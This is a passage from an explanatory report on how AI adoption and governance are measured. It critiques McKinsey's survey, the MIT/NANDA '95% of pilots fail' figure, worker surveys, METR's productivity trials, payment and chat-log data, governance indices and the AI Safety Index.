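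If a country produces 10% of the world's output but supplies 5% of the respondents, this weighting makes each of its answers count about twice. It doesn't correct for firm size, industry or interest in AI. It also hardly changes the headline figure, because the unweighted share of respondents reporting regular use is already 88.5% (1,521 of 1,719).

The method note doesn't say how McKinsey found its respondents or how many people it invited, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate. On its survey page, McKinsey invites readers to "Participate in our research", and 552 of the 2026 respondents, about a third, had also completed the 2025 survey. These facts suggest that McKinsey relies partly on a standing pool of contacts or volunteers.

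McKinsey describes the participants as coming from all levels of their organisations, but most are senior. Among the 1,490 whose roles appear in a chart about using AI at work, 72% were top executives, other executives or senior managers. Seniority made little difference to reported productivity, with roughly 80% of people at every level saying that AI had made them more productive. But 47% of middle managers and more junior staff reported a strain such as mental fatigue, compared with 31% of the executives and senior managers.

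A footnote defines AI use as "regular use of AI in at least 1 function", where a function is an area of work such as marketing or human resources. The report prints the full wording of some other questions but not this one, and the footnote doesn't define how often counts as "regular".

The 89% is a share of respondents, several of whom could work for the same company. McKinsey's charts label the figures "% of respondents", but the distinction is easily lost. In a commentary in the report, Tinkoff describes the 37% of respondents who credit AI with some profit as "37 percent of organizations". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) describe McKinsey's earlier figure of 78% as a share of "workers surveyed", which sounds like a sample of ordinary staff.

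### Why the figure is so much higher than the official one

A large firm can easily meet the "at least one function" test. Suppose each team in a firm has a 5% chance of using AI regularly, independently of the other teams. A firm with two teams then has about a 10% chance of counting as a user, while one with 50 teams has about a 92% chance.

McKinsey's results for AI agents, which plan and carry out work in several steps, show the same effect. At most 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in any single function, meaning that they had moved beyond pilots there. But 40% of respondents from billion-dollar organisations, and 22% from smaller ones, reported scaling agents in at least one function.

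In the official survey, 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026. If every McKinsey respondent had worked for a firm of that size, and those firms had used AI at the official rate, McKinsey's figure would have been about 41%. Firm size can therefore explain roughly 16 of the 64 percentage points between 25% and 89%.

McKinsey's numbers also suggest that organisation size isn't the main cause. Even if every respondent from a billion-dollar organisation reported AI use, about 83% of the others must have done so too for the total to reach 89%. But many of the others may work for firms with hundreds of employees, since $1 billion is a high threshold.

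McKinsey counts AI use in any business function, but this no longer explains much of the gap between its rate and the Census Bureau's, because the bureau's question has also covered every function since November 2025. The bureau asks about the last two weeks and McKinsey sets no period, but a firm that uses AI regularly will usually have used it in the last two weeks. When the bureau asked more broadly about any use by employees in the past six months, its rate was only five points higher, or nine when weighted by employment.

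Firm size and the time period don't explain the remaining roughly 40 points. Some of this may come from the mix of countries, which is hard to check because McKinsey gives no separate American rate. Some may come from having one person answer for a whole company. An executive who uses a chatbot every day may count that as company use, while a colleague may not. A survey could measure this by asking several people in each company and counting how often they disagree.

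The largest cause may be who chooses to answer. Executives with nothing to say about AI have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Outsiders can't check for this bias the way Grace and colleagues did in ESPAI, because they don't know whom McKinsey invited.

Surveys run without a consultancy can also produce high figures. About half a year earlier, the executive survey run with the help of central banks found that 69.4% of its American firms, before weighting, used AI.

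### What the "MIT" 95% is a share of

By contrast, Fortune (2025) reported in August that only about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots "achieve rapid revenue acceleration", and that most of the rest had little or no measurable effect on profits. Other outlets repeated this as an MIT finding that 95% of pilots fail, which became one of the best-known business statistics about AI that year.

The source was *The GenAI Divide*, a 26-page report that Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote with Project NANDA, which began at MIT and develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Fortune's article gave larger numbers than the report, 150 interviews and 350 employees.

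The 95% appears to come from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% of organisations that had not successfully implemented a task-specific tool include the 80% that had never piloted one. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded. Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours compares the 95% to a divorce statistic that includes people who have never been on a date.

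Even the quarter is a share of organisations, not pilots, and one organisation can run many pilots. The interviewers' questionnaire included questions on how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many it had deployed at scale. The totals from those answers would give a real failure rate for pilots, but the report doesn't publish them.

The report also describes success in several ways. Its opening sentence says that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". The summary then says that 5% of pilots are "extracting millions in value", and that 5% of organisations got a tool into production. A note under the chart counts a tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profits, while the appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance targets.

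A tool that saved a modest amount of money could fail the chart's test and still give its owner some return. The chart also shows that 40% of organisations had successfully implemented general-purpose chatbots. The report sets these aside because they mainly make individuals more productive and don't directly raise profits.

Werbach (2025), a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a similar objection in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*. Werbach read the MIT report several times and found no support for "zero return". The interviewers had asked about measurable returns, and Werbach found it suspicious that the report didn't publish the answers.

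According to the report, the chart's figures are based on individual interviews. If the figures cover all 52 organisations, about ten had piloted a task-specific tool and about three had succeeded. With random samples, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 16% for three successes out of 52, and about 11% to 60% for three out of ten. These organisations weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

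The figures that critics offer instead have the same weakness. Wiblin says that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the quarter is a share of organisations, not applications, and a productivity gain alone could count as success. *How 95% escaped into the world* (2026) suggests that about 85% of organisations saw no clearly measurable effect on profits, but there is little more evidence for that figure than there was for 95%.

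That article's author also asked the two MIT academics who worked on the report for an explanation, but they didn't reply. Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, called it "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece" and said the researchers had posted it briefly to invite feedback. MIT's press office confirmed that MIT investigators were involved and that the work was unpublished. The report calls the chart's figures "directionally accurate" and says six months may be too short to judge complex systems, so the report may understate success. These caveats are reasonable for a draft, but they contradict the certainty of the report's first sentence.

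The results of McKinsey's survey depend heavily on how success is defined. In 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed something to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025. But only 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and also called its impact "significant". The 6% doesn't confirm the NANDA report's 5%, because the two surveys covered different tools and defined success differently. The 37% comes closer to measuring whether organisations get any return at all, and it doesn't fit with 95% getting none.

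### Having a policy and following it

Surveys also ask executives how their companies govern AI, such as whether they have a policy, a committee or a process for handling risks. *Board Agenda*, a magazine for company directors, reports that in an earlier McKinsey survey, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing its governance. That answer could describe a chief executive who reviews every major AI project, or one who is nominally responsible for everything the company does.

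Questions like these invite social desirability bias, respondents' tendency to give answers that make them look good. An executive knows that "yes, we check AI's output" sounds better than "no". If half of all companies have an AI policy, and a fifth of executives at the other companies claim to have one, the survey will report that 60% of companies have a policy.

A list experiment can reduce this bias. A random half of the executives see four harmless statements and report how many are true of their company, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus "we have no process for checking AI output". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, about 40% of companies have no process, and no executive has to admit it directly. The method needs a large sample because the harmless statements add random variation.

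Vague wording lets respondents give a flattering answer without lying. McKinsey asks which AI-related risks organisations are "working to mitigate", which could describe anything from a draft memo to a full testing programme. Its "high performers", the 6% that report large profits from AI, say they are working on more risks than other organisations. But the same person reports both the profits and the precautions, so someone who tends to present their company well could exaggerate both.

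Even an accurate answer about a policy doesn't show whether staff follow it. Suppose 60 of 100 companies have a written AI policy, 40 have trained their staff in it, and 25 have checked in the past year whether people comply. A survey could accurately report that 60%, 40% or 25% of these companies govern their use of AI, depending on which of these it counts. Asking employees whether they know of a policy could produce another figure.

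The NANDA report gives some evidence that practice differs from official arrangements. Only 40% of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, often without the IT department's approval. The 90% figure counts any company with at least one such worker, so it doesn't show that 90% of employees use AI, although the report's chart labels it that way. It also doesn't show how many people broke a rule, since some companies may not have had one.

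### How a sponsor can shape a survey

Tinkoff and Van der Veken are leaders of QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business. In their report, they recommend redesigning how work is done, which is the kind of project consultancies sell. The report is subtitled "On the road to ROI" (return on investment), although the share of respondents who reported a profit from AI had not risen in a year.

The recommendation comes from comparing 92 high performers with 1,429 other respondents. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The margin of error for a random sample of 92 is at most about ten points, so a gap this big is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap doesn't prove that redesigning work raises profits, because companies that were already making money from AI may have had more reason to reorganise around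 it.

None of this suggests that McKinsey falsified anything. In the same report, McKinsey says that profits from AI are flat and that last year's respondents greatly overestimated job cuts, neither of which helps to sell AI projects. But a sponsor can influence a report just by choosing the topic, the questions and the title.

NANDA had a more direct interest in its report's conclusion. The report argued that AI tools fail because they don't remember or learn, and that the infrastructure for better ones includes NANDA's own framework. Wiblin criticises the report for having no conflict-of-interest statement, though the project's name is on the cover and the main text describes what its framework is for.

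It also claimed that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools built in-house. This result favours companies that sell AI tools. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, and the report admits that it lacks precise data on this. The table heading, "% of Deployments", suggests that the figures may instead be shares of the tools that succeeded. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the chart, where only a quarter of the organisations that piloted a tool succeeded, although the report may have defined success differently.

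Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), a follow-up to its original story, found no sign that NANDA had skewed its results but advised readers to consider the source. That seems fair, since confused denominators explain the errors without dishonesty, but people tend to check a convenient result less carefully. Readers do this too, and Werbach calls the report's success with AI sceptics an example of confirmation bias.

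### What a repeated survey can show

A survey with an unrepresentative sample can still measure change. If it overstates AI use by 30 points in each of two years, subtracting one result from the other removes the error. This only works if the questions and the kinds of people who answer stay much the same.

McKinsey's adoption series fails this test in several places. Its 2026 report and McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* give the changing definitions and results:

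| Definition of AI use | Years | Results |
|---|---|---|
| In a core part of the business or at scale | 2017 | 20% |
| At least one AI capability in processes or products | 2018–2019 | 47%, 58% |
| Adopted in at least one function | 2020–2024 | 50%, 56%, 50%, 55%, 72%, 78% |
| Regular use in at least one function | 2025–2026 | 88%, 89% |

Each time the definition changed, the figure rose or fell by at least eight points, so a single trend line from 20% to 89% is misleading. The rise from 55% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 is better evidence of real growth because the definition stayed the same. The latest rise, from 88% to 89%, is too small to distinguish from chance, and a figure this close to 100% can't rise much further.

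Questions about how widely organisations use AI are now more informative. Among respondents whose organisations use AI, the share who said their organisation was scaling it across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year. For random samples of this size, chance would usually produce a difference of less than 3.5 points. The share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% at billion-dollar organisations but stayed at 22% at smaller ones. This comparison between groups in the same survey can hold even if the overall percentages are wrong, as long as the bias is similar in both groups.

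Repeating a survey also lets researchers compare expectations with results. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents at AI-using organisations expected AI to reduce their total workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both times, so a change in respondents doesn't explain the difference.

In the 2026 survey, 39% of respondents expect AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year. If they overestimate by as much as the previous year's respondents did, the actual share will be about 17%, though one earlier comparison is a weak basis for a forecast. Even 14% may be far too high for firms in general, since only about 2% of AI-using firms in the Census Bureau's survey said AI had reduced their employment over six months.

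## Worker surveys, usage logs and payment records

Firms can report only the AI use that their managers know about. Workers know about their own use, but they may misremember or exaggerate it. Companies that sell AI or process payments for it have records that don't depend on memory, but these records cover only their own customers.

### Two surveys of American workers

The two main series on workers are both quarterly surveys. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, and the polling company Gallup runs the other. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first in detail. Gallup describes the second on its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, which tracks the company's results.

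| | Real-Time Population Survey | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | Employees of organisations, aged 18 and over |
| Sample | Opt-in online panel | Panel recruited at random |
| Workers per round | About 3,700 | About 23,000 |
| Technology | Generative AI | AI |
| Counts as a user | Says yes to using it for their job | Uses it at work at least a few times a year |
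| Latest result | 45% (May 2026) | 53% (August 2026) |

Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that Gallup's figure was 52% in the spring of 2026, when both surveys ran. Samples of this size would rarely differ by seven points by chance.

The difference in questions probably explains much of the gap. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Gallup's question, as quoted in EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025), is "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", with seven possible answers from "daily" to "never". Someone who has used a chatbot twice since January can choose "a few times a year" and count as a user in Gallup's figures, but might well answer no to Bick and colleagues. Gallup's question also covers older kinds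 of AI that aren't generative.

Gallup also asks employees whether their organisation has integrated AI, and in August 2026, 49% said it had. Gallup then restates this on its page as "49% of U.S. organizations", but the figure is a share of employees, which gives large firms more weight. In the spring, a fifth of employees didn't know.

### Ever, last week and every day

Both surveys produce several adoption rates from the same people. Allen gives three for the Real-Time Population Survey in November 2025, and Gallup gives three for August 2026:

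| Survey | Definition of use at work | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | Any use | 40.7% |
| | At least once last week | 35.2% |
| | Daily last week | 12% |
| Gallup | A few times a year or more | 53% |
| | A few times a week or more | 32% |
| | Daily | 16% |

A journalist could accurately report from Gallup's survey either that most American employees use AI at work or that five in six don't use it daily.

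Asking about a shorter period misses occasional users, since someone who uses AI once a month has only about a one-in-four chance of having used it in any given week. But in the Real-Time Population Survey, 86% of those who said they used generative AI for their job had used it in the previous week. People seem to take "Do you use" to mean "Do you regularly use", so even this survey's broadest rate mostly counts regular users.

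The order of the questions has a similar effect. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming explain that only people who say they use generative AI outside their job are asked about last week. Someone who tried it once last week but doesn't think of themselves as a user is never asked about it.

A daily rate can be a share of all workers or only of those who use generative AI. Allen cites a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which 33% of workers who used generative AI did so daily. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 12% of all workers used it daily and 40.7% used it at all, so the equivalent figure is 12 divided by 40.7, or 29%. The two surveys roughly agree, though comparing 33% with 12% would suggest a large conflict.

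The share of work hours that involve generative AI is much smaller than the share of workers who use it. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, but it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1% in 2024. LEAP's experts expected the share of hours to reach 18% in 2030. If it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach only 11% or 12% by mid-2030, so their forecast requires faster growth.

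Adoption also looks lower when the survey asks about particular tasks. Bick and colleagues show each worker the ten most important activities for their occupation, taken from O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database, and ask which ones they do and which they regularly use generative AI for. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 87% of computer and information research scientists use it for their jobs, but no task in the economy has an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks exceed 50%. Workers in the same occupation use AI for different parts of the job.

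Published figures can also change later. A February 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 23% of workers in late 2024 had used generative AI in the previous week. The later data that Allen used imply 26% for November 2024. Perhaps the team changed its weights. Combining the old 23% with a newer figure would add about three points of growth that didn't happen, so both figures in a growth estimate should come from the same edition of the data.

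### What false answers could do

The Real-Time Population Survey's opt-in panel has about 15 million members. Some of the survey's responses may come from careless people or AI bots. The study Langer cites found signs of such responses on opt-in panels.

Suppose a share *f* of the responses are false, and a share *y* of those say yes. If *p* is the true rate among genuine respondents, the survey will report

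(1 − *f*)*p* + *fy*.

Working backwards from the latest 45.2% gives the following true rates:

| False responses | If all of them say yes | If half say yes | If none say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 45% | 48% |
| 10% | 39% | 45% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 44% | 57% |

Random false answers would change the reported rate little, because it is already close to half. Errors that lean one way would distort it more, and Pew's tests suggest that careless opt-in respondents lean towards yes. An increase in false yes answers could also look like growth in AI use. If bots that always said yes had gone from none of the sample to 10%, the reported rate would have risen from 39% to 45% with no change in actual use.

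The survey's own daily rate is some evidence that false responses aren't a large problem. If 10% of the November 2025 responses had been false and all of those had claimed daily use, only about 2% of the genuine respondents could have been daily users. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports a daily rate of 13% in February 2026 from Gallup's panel, which a bot can't simply join. False respondents could still be answering yes to the first question and choosing a moderate answer to the second.

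Bick and colleagues drop anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers. Staff at Qualtrics, the company that runs the panel, remove responses that look suspicious, and the researchers screen written answers for signs of bots. These checks should catch people who click at random, but they work less well against a capable AI program, which can wait a few minutes, write a plausible sentence and make the promise. A real person might also get a chatbot to answer the survey. That person is certainly an AI user, though perhaps not at work.

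Wrong answers can distort the figures for small groups the most. In the survey, adoption among laundry and dry-cleaning workers is 49%, about double what common measures of an occupation's exposure to AI predict. Equitable Growth suggests that these workers use AI to plan and look things up. But few of the roughly 14,000 workers in the data can be laundry workers, so a handful of people who picked the wrong occupation, or made one up, could change that figure a lot while hardly affecting the national rate.

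Even when respondents are honest, the sample can be biased towards people who like computers. Before weighting, graduates in computing, mathematics and statistics were the most overrepresented graduates in the survey. The team weights by occupation as well as demographics, which brings the results closer to official data on degrees, though they still don't match exactly.

### Feeling faster

Workers can fairly easily say whether they used a chatbot last week. It is much harder for them to say how much time it saved, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

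METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this kind of guess in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), yet the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

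The 19% comes from a small group of specialists using the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how AI affects programmers now. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18% less time to complete tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

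Even those results are probably too pessimistic. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR thinks AI probably sped the developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

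The first trial's finding about self-report is the part that still holds. Skilled people, judging work they knew well, got the direction of the effect wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the Real-Time Population Survey's estimate that generative AI saves 2.2% of all work hours (about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users), and about Gallup's finding that 77% of employees who use AI for coding say it has improved their productivity. Those workers may well be right, since the tools have improved so much, but their own reports are weak evidence. The trial doesn't justify subtracting a fixed amount from such figures, because nobody knows whether today's users misjudge the effect in the same way.

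AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use it to make a chart in one hour that would have taken 16 hours by hand. Without AI, the researcher would never have made the chart, and it may be worth only an hour or two of their time, so counting 15 hours saved would overstate the benefit. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. The answers are still self-reports, but the question about value is closer to what an employer wants to know.

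### What payments show

Payment records don't rely on anyone's judgement. Ramp, an American company that provides businesses with payment cards and software for paying invoices, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, puts the share at 46.6% for December 2025. Of Ramp's customers, 36.8% were paying OpenAI, 16.7% Anthropic and 4.3% Google. These shares add up to more than 46.6% because some businesses pay more than one company.

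Kharazian argues that the Census Bureau's survey was missing a lot of AI use, and the jump in the official rate after the bureau changed its question supports this. But the new official rate was only 18%, and Ramp's 46.6% isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Ramp's customers are businesses that chose a modern system for managing their spending, and they may be quicker than others to buy new software, which would make Ramp's figure too high for American businesses as a whole.

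Other gaps make Ramp's figure too low. Ramp can't record a business whose staff use free chatbots or pay for their own subscriptions. It says it probably undercounts users of Google's Gemini, which many businesses get at no extra charge with their office software. Payment also doesn't prove use, and a company that bought one subscription and forgot about it counts as much as one that spends millions.

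Nobody can assume that these errors cancel out, and weighting Ramp's customers by size and industry wouldn't correct for any greater interest in technology.

### What chat logs can count

AI companies have even more detailed records, since every conversation passes through their computers. The Anthropic Economic Index uses conversations with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI has published a similar study of ChatGPT, and Microsoft has published one of its assistant Copilot. All three sort conversations by the kind of work involved, using O\*NET's lists, but Bick and colleagues found that they count different things:

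| Product | Unit counted | How it is classified |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | One message from a user | One activity, with the ten previous messages as context |
| Claude | A whole conversation | One task |
| Copilot | A whole conversation | One or more activities, sharing the weight equally |

A user who sends ChatGPT 20 messages about a spreadsheet adds 20 to OpenAI's total. The same exchange with Claude adds one to Anthropic's.

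None of these logs can give an adoption rate, because people who don't use the product aren't in them. They give shares of use, which can rank tasks very differently from adoption rates. The number of chats about a task is

*ω* × *a* × *n*,

where *ω* is how much of the task people do, *a* is the share of it for which they use AI, and *n* is the number of chats each use takes. Suppose an office writes 100 reports and builds 100 spreadsheets. Its staff use AI for 50 of the reports, with one chat each, and for ten of the spreadsheets, with ten chats each. The log will contain 50 chats about reports and 100 about spreadsheets, although AI helped with five times as many reports.

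The companies also have different customers. The original OpenAI and Anthropic studies excluded accounts provided by employers, which probably removed a lot of ordinary office work, though both have since released some data on business use. Each company's logs cover only its own products.

When Bick and colleagues compared the three logs with their own survey, the results hardly looked like measurements of the same thing. For each source, this table includes the activity with the largest share of AI use:

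| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written materials | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the classifiers, the programs that assign chats to activities. A classifier has the text of a chat but usually not the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data, the request belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise" in O\*NET. A classifier is likely to label it "Analyze data to identify trends", which isn't on O\*NET's list for economics professors. Chats from every kind of job therefore end up in a few general categories.

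This matters most when researchers use the logs to estimate which occupations use AI. If a teacher's request for help with a letter is classified as "editing", and O\*NET lists editing mainly for editors, the teacher's use of AI will be counted under editors. Several studies of AI's effect on jobs have used occupation figures made this way.

But the survey's 0.1% share for editing is unrealistically low. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing, so nearly everyone else had no way to report it. In Gallup's spring 2026 survey, which offered a plain list of uses, 51% of AI users chose writing and editing, more than chose anything else. Earlier rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey also found that writing was the most common use. ChatGPT's logs therefore give a better picture of how common writing and editing are.

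The sources agree moderately well about which activities involve more AI use, but badly about how much more. When the 332 activities are compared only by rank, the survey's correlation with the logs is 0.40 for ChatGPT, 0.57 for Claude and 0.35 for Copilot, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rank correlations between the logs themselves are higher, at 0.62 to 0.69. When the size of the differences also counts, the survey's correlations with the logs fall to 0.11, 0.34 and 0.10, but a few very large categories dominate that measure. Some of the remaining difference may be due to timing, since the Claude data came out in March 2025 and the survey answers run from August 2025 to May 2026.

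### Agreement on growth

Surveys and records agree more on the direction of change in AI use than on its level. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the Real-Time Population Survey's rate rose from 40.7% to 45.2% and Gallup's from 46% to 52%. The Census Bureau's rate for firms rose from about 18% to 20.6% over roughly the same period. Despite their different levels, all three rates grew by 11% to 15% of their starting values. Payment records also show growth, and more than half of the businesses in the St. Louis Fed's analysis were paying for AI by September 2026.

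Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a page updated in November 2026, lists three series on AI use at work and notes that the one by Hartley and colleagues has fallen. The fall probably reflects a change in who answered Hartley's survey rather than a real decline, because data on firms, payments and Gallup's much larger random sample all show increases.

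All of these sources may miss the use of AI built into other tools, which is becoming more common. Stanford's researchers point out that people may not report using AI when it is part of something like a spelling checker. Payment records can miss it too, since a company that buys office software with AI included may get a single bill with no mention of AI.

### A billion users a week or a month

The largest numbers come from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. A monthly count also includes people who used the product that month but not in a given week, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

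Suppose 600 million people use an app every week, and another 400 million use it once a month. About a quarter of the second group will use the app in a typical week, so the company could announce either 700 million weekly users or 1 billion monthly users.

OpenAI's monthly total must be at least as high as its weekly 1.2 billion, and Gemini's weekly total can't be higher than its monthly one. OpenAI was therefore probably ahead on either measure, but the announcements don't show by how much. OpenAI's figure also covers the whole company, while Alphabet's covers one app and leaves out people who use Gemini only through Google's other products. Unless a company can match accounts to people, someone with separate accounts for home and work may count twice.

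## Governance indices and counts of laws and incidents

Nobody can directly measure how well a government or company manages AI, so some researchers grade many practices and combine the grades into a single score, called a composite index. Others count things that are easier to observe, such as AI laws or accidents involving AI.

### From indicators to a ranking

Index makers start by choosing indicators, such as whether a country has an AI strategy or how many inspectors its regulator employs. They have a lot of freedom in this choice. The consultancy Oxford Insights used 69 indicators in its 2025 index of governments' readiness for AI, while the *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), a ranking of AI governance in 40 countries, used 43.

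They then score each indicator and put the scores on a common scale, because you can't add inspectors to strategies. One common formula is

100 × (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where *x* is the country's figure and the lowest and highest are taken across all the countries. If a country has 20 inspectors, and others have between 0 and 25, it scores 80. If a country with 50 inspectors joins the index the next year, the first country's score drops to 40, though nothing there has changed.

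Finally, they multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose an index has only two indicators:

| | Strategy | Enforcement | Total, weights 70% and 30% | Total, weights 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 50 | 78 | 62 |
| Country B | 60 | 75 | 64.5 | 70.5 |

Country A leads whenever strategy gets more than about 45% of the weight. No measurement can show which weights are right, because that depends on what you think good governance is.

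Real countries often look more like A than B. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* announces the July 2026 edition of another index, which compares 135 countries and finds that laws and strategies are spreading faster than the means of enforcing them. An index weighted mostly toward written policy would show much more progress than one weighted mostly toward enforcement.

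Weighting everything equally is also a choice. According to *Data Critique*, a review on a University of California website, Oxford Insights averaged the scores at each level of its 2024 readiness index, up to three broad pillars that counted equally. Under this method, an indicator in a group of two counts five times as much as one in an equally weighted group of ten.

Egypt's 2025 result shows how much a country's total can depend on the weight given to one pillar. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt scored 100 for policy capacity but 57.5 overall, which put it 51st of 195 countries. If the index's six pillars counted equally, Egypt averaged 49 on the other five, and doubling the weight of policy capacity would raise its total to about 64.

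The same article says Egypt climbed 14 places in a year, but its score rose by only 1.9 points. In the meantime, Oxford Insights had replaced 40 indicators in the index with 69 and added seven countries. It had also changed the main question from how ready governments are to use AI in public services to how well they can use it to benefit the public, according to the news site ComplexDiscovery. Nobody can tell from the ranks how much Egypt improved. Small differences in score can also look large as ranks. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, puts the Philippines 49th with 57.76 points, two places above Egypt but only about a quarter of a point ahead.

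### Seven experts grade nine companies

The best-known index of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire with 35 questions. Five companies returned it. A panel of seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, although not every expert graded every domain. The experts could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

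The table compares the latest results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
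| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. (The grade appears as a C+ in one place in the institute's report, but the results table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give a C.) One expert changing one grade could account for the whole drop. If five experts graded a domain and one of them changed a B to a C, the domain score would fall by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03.

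Like averaged forecasts, the averaged grades don't show how much the experts disagreed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help the experts be frank. But it also means outsiders can't tell which differences between companies are larger than the differences between graders.

Anthropic's first place doesn't depend much on the weights, because it led in five of the six domains. The lower rankings depend on them more. Z.ai finished two places above xAI, even though xAI's letter grade was at least as good in five of the six domains. Most of Z.ai's lead came from the Current Harms domain, where Z.ai got a C- and xAI got an F.

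xAI's score fell more than any other company's except DeepSeek's, and the fall has several possible causes. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel. For the first time since the index began, xAI had also failed to return the questionnaire. Returning it is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, where xAI's grade dropped from C to D. Worse conduct may explain some of the fall, but the total score doesn't show how much.

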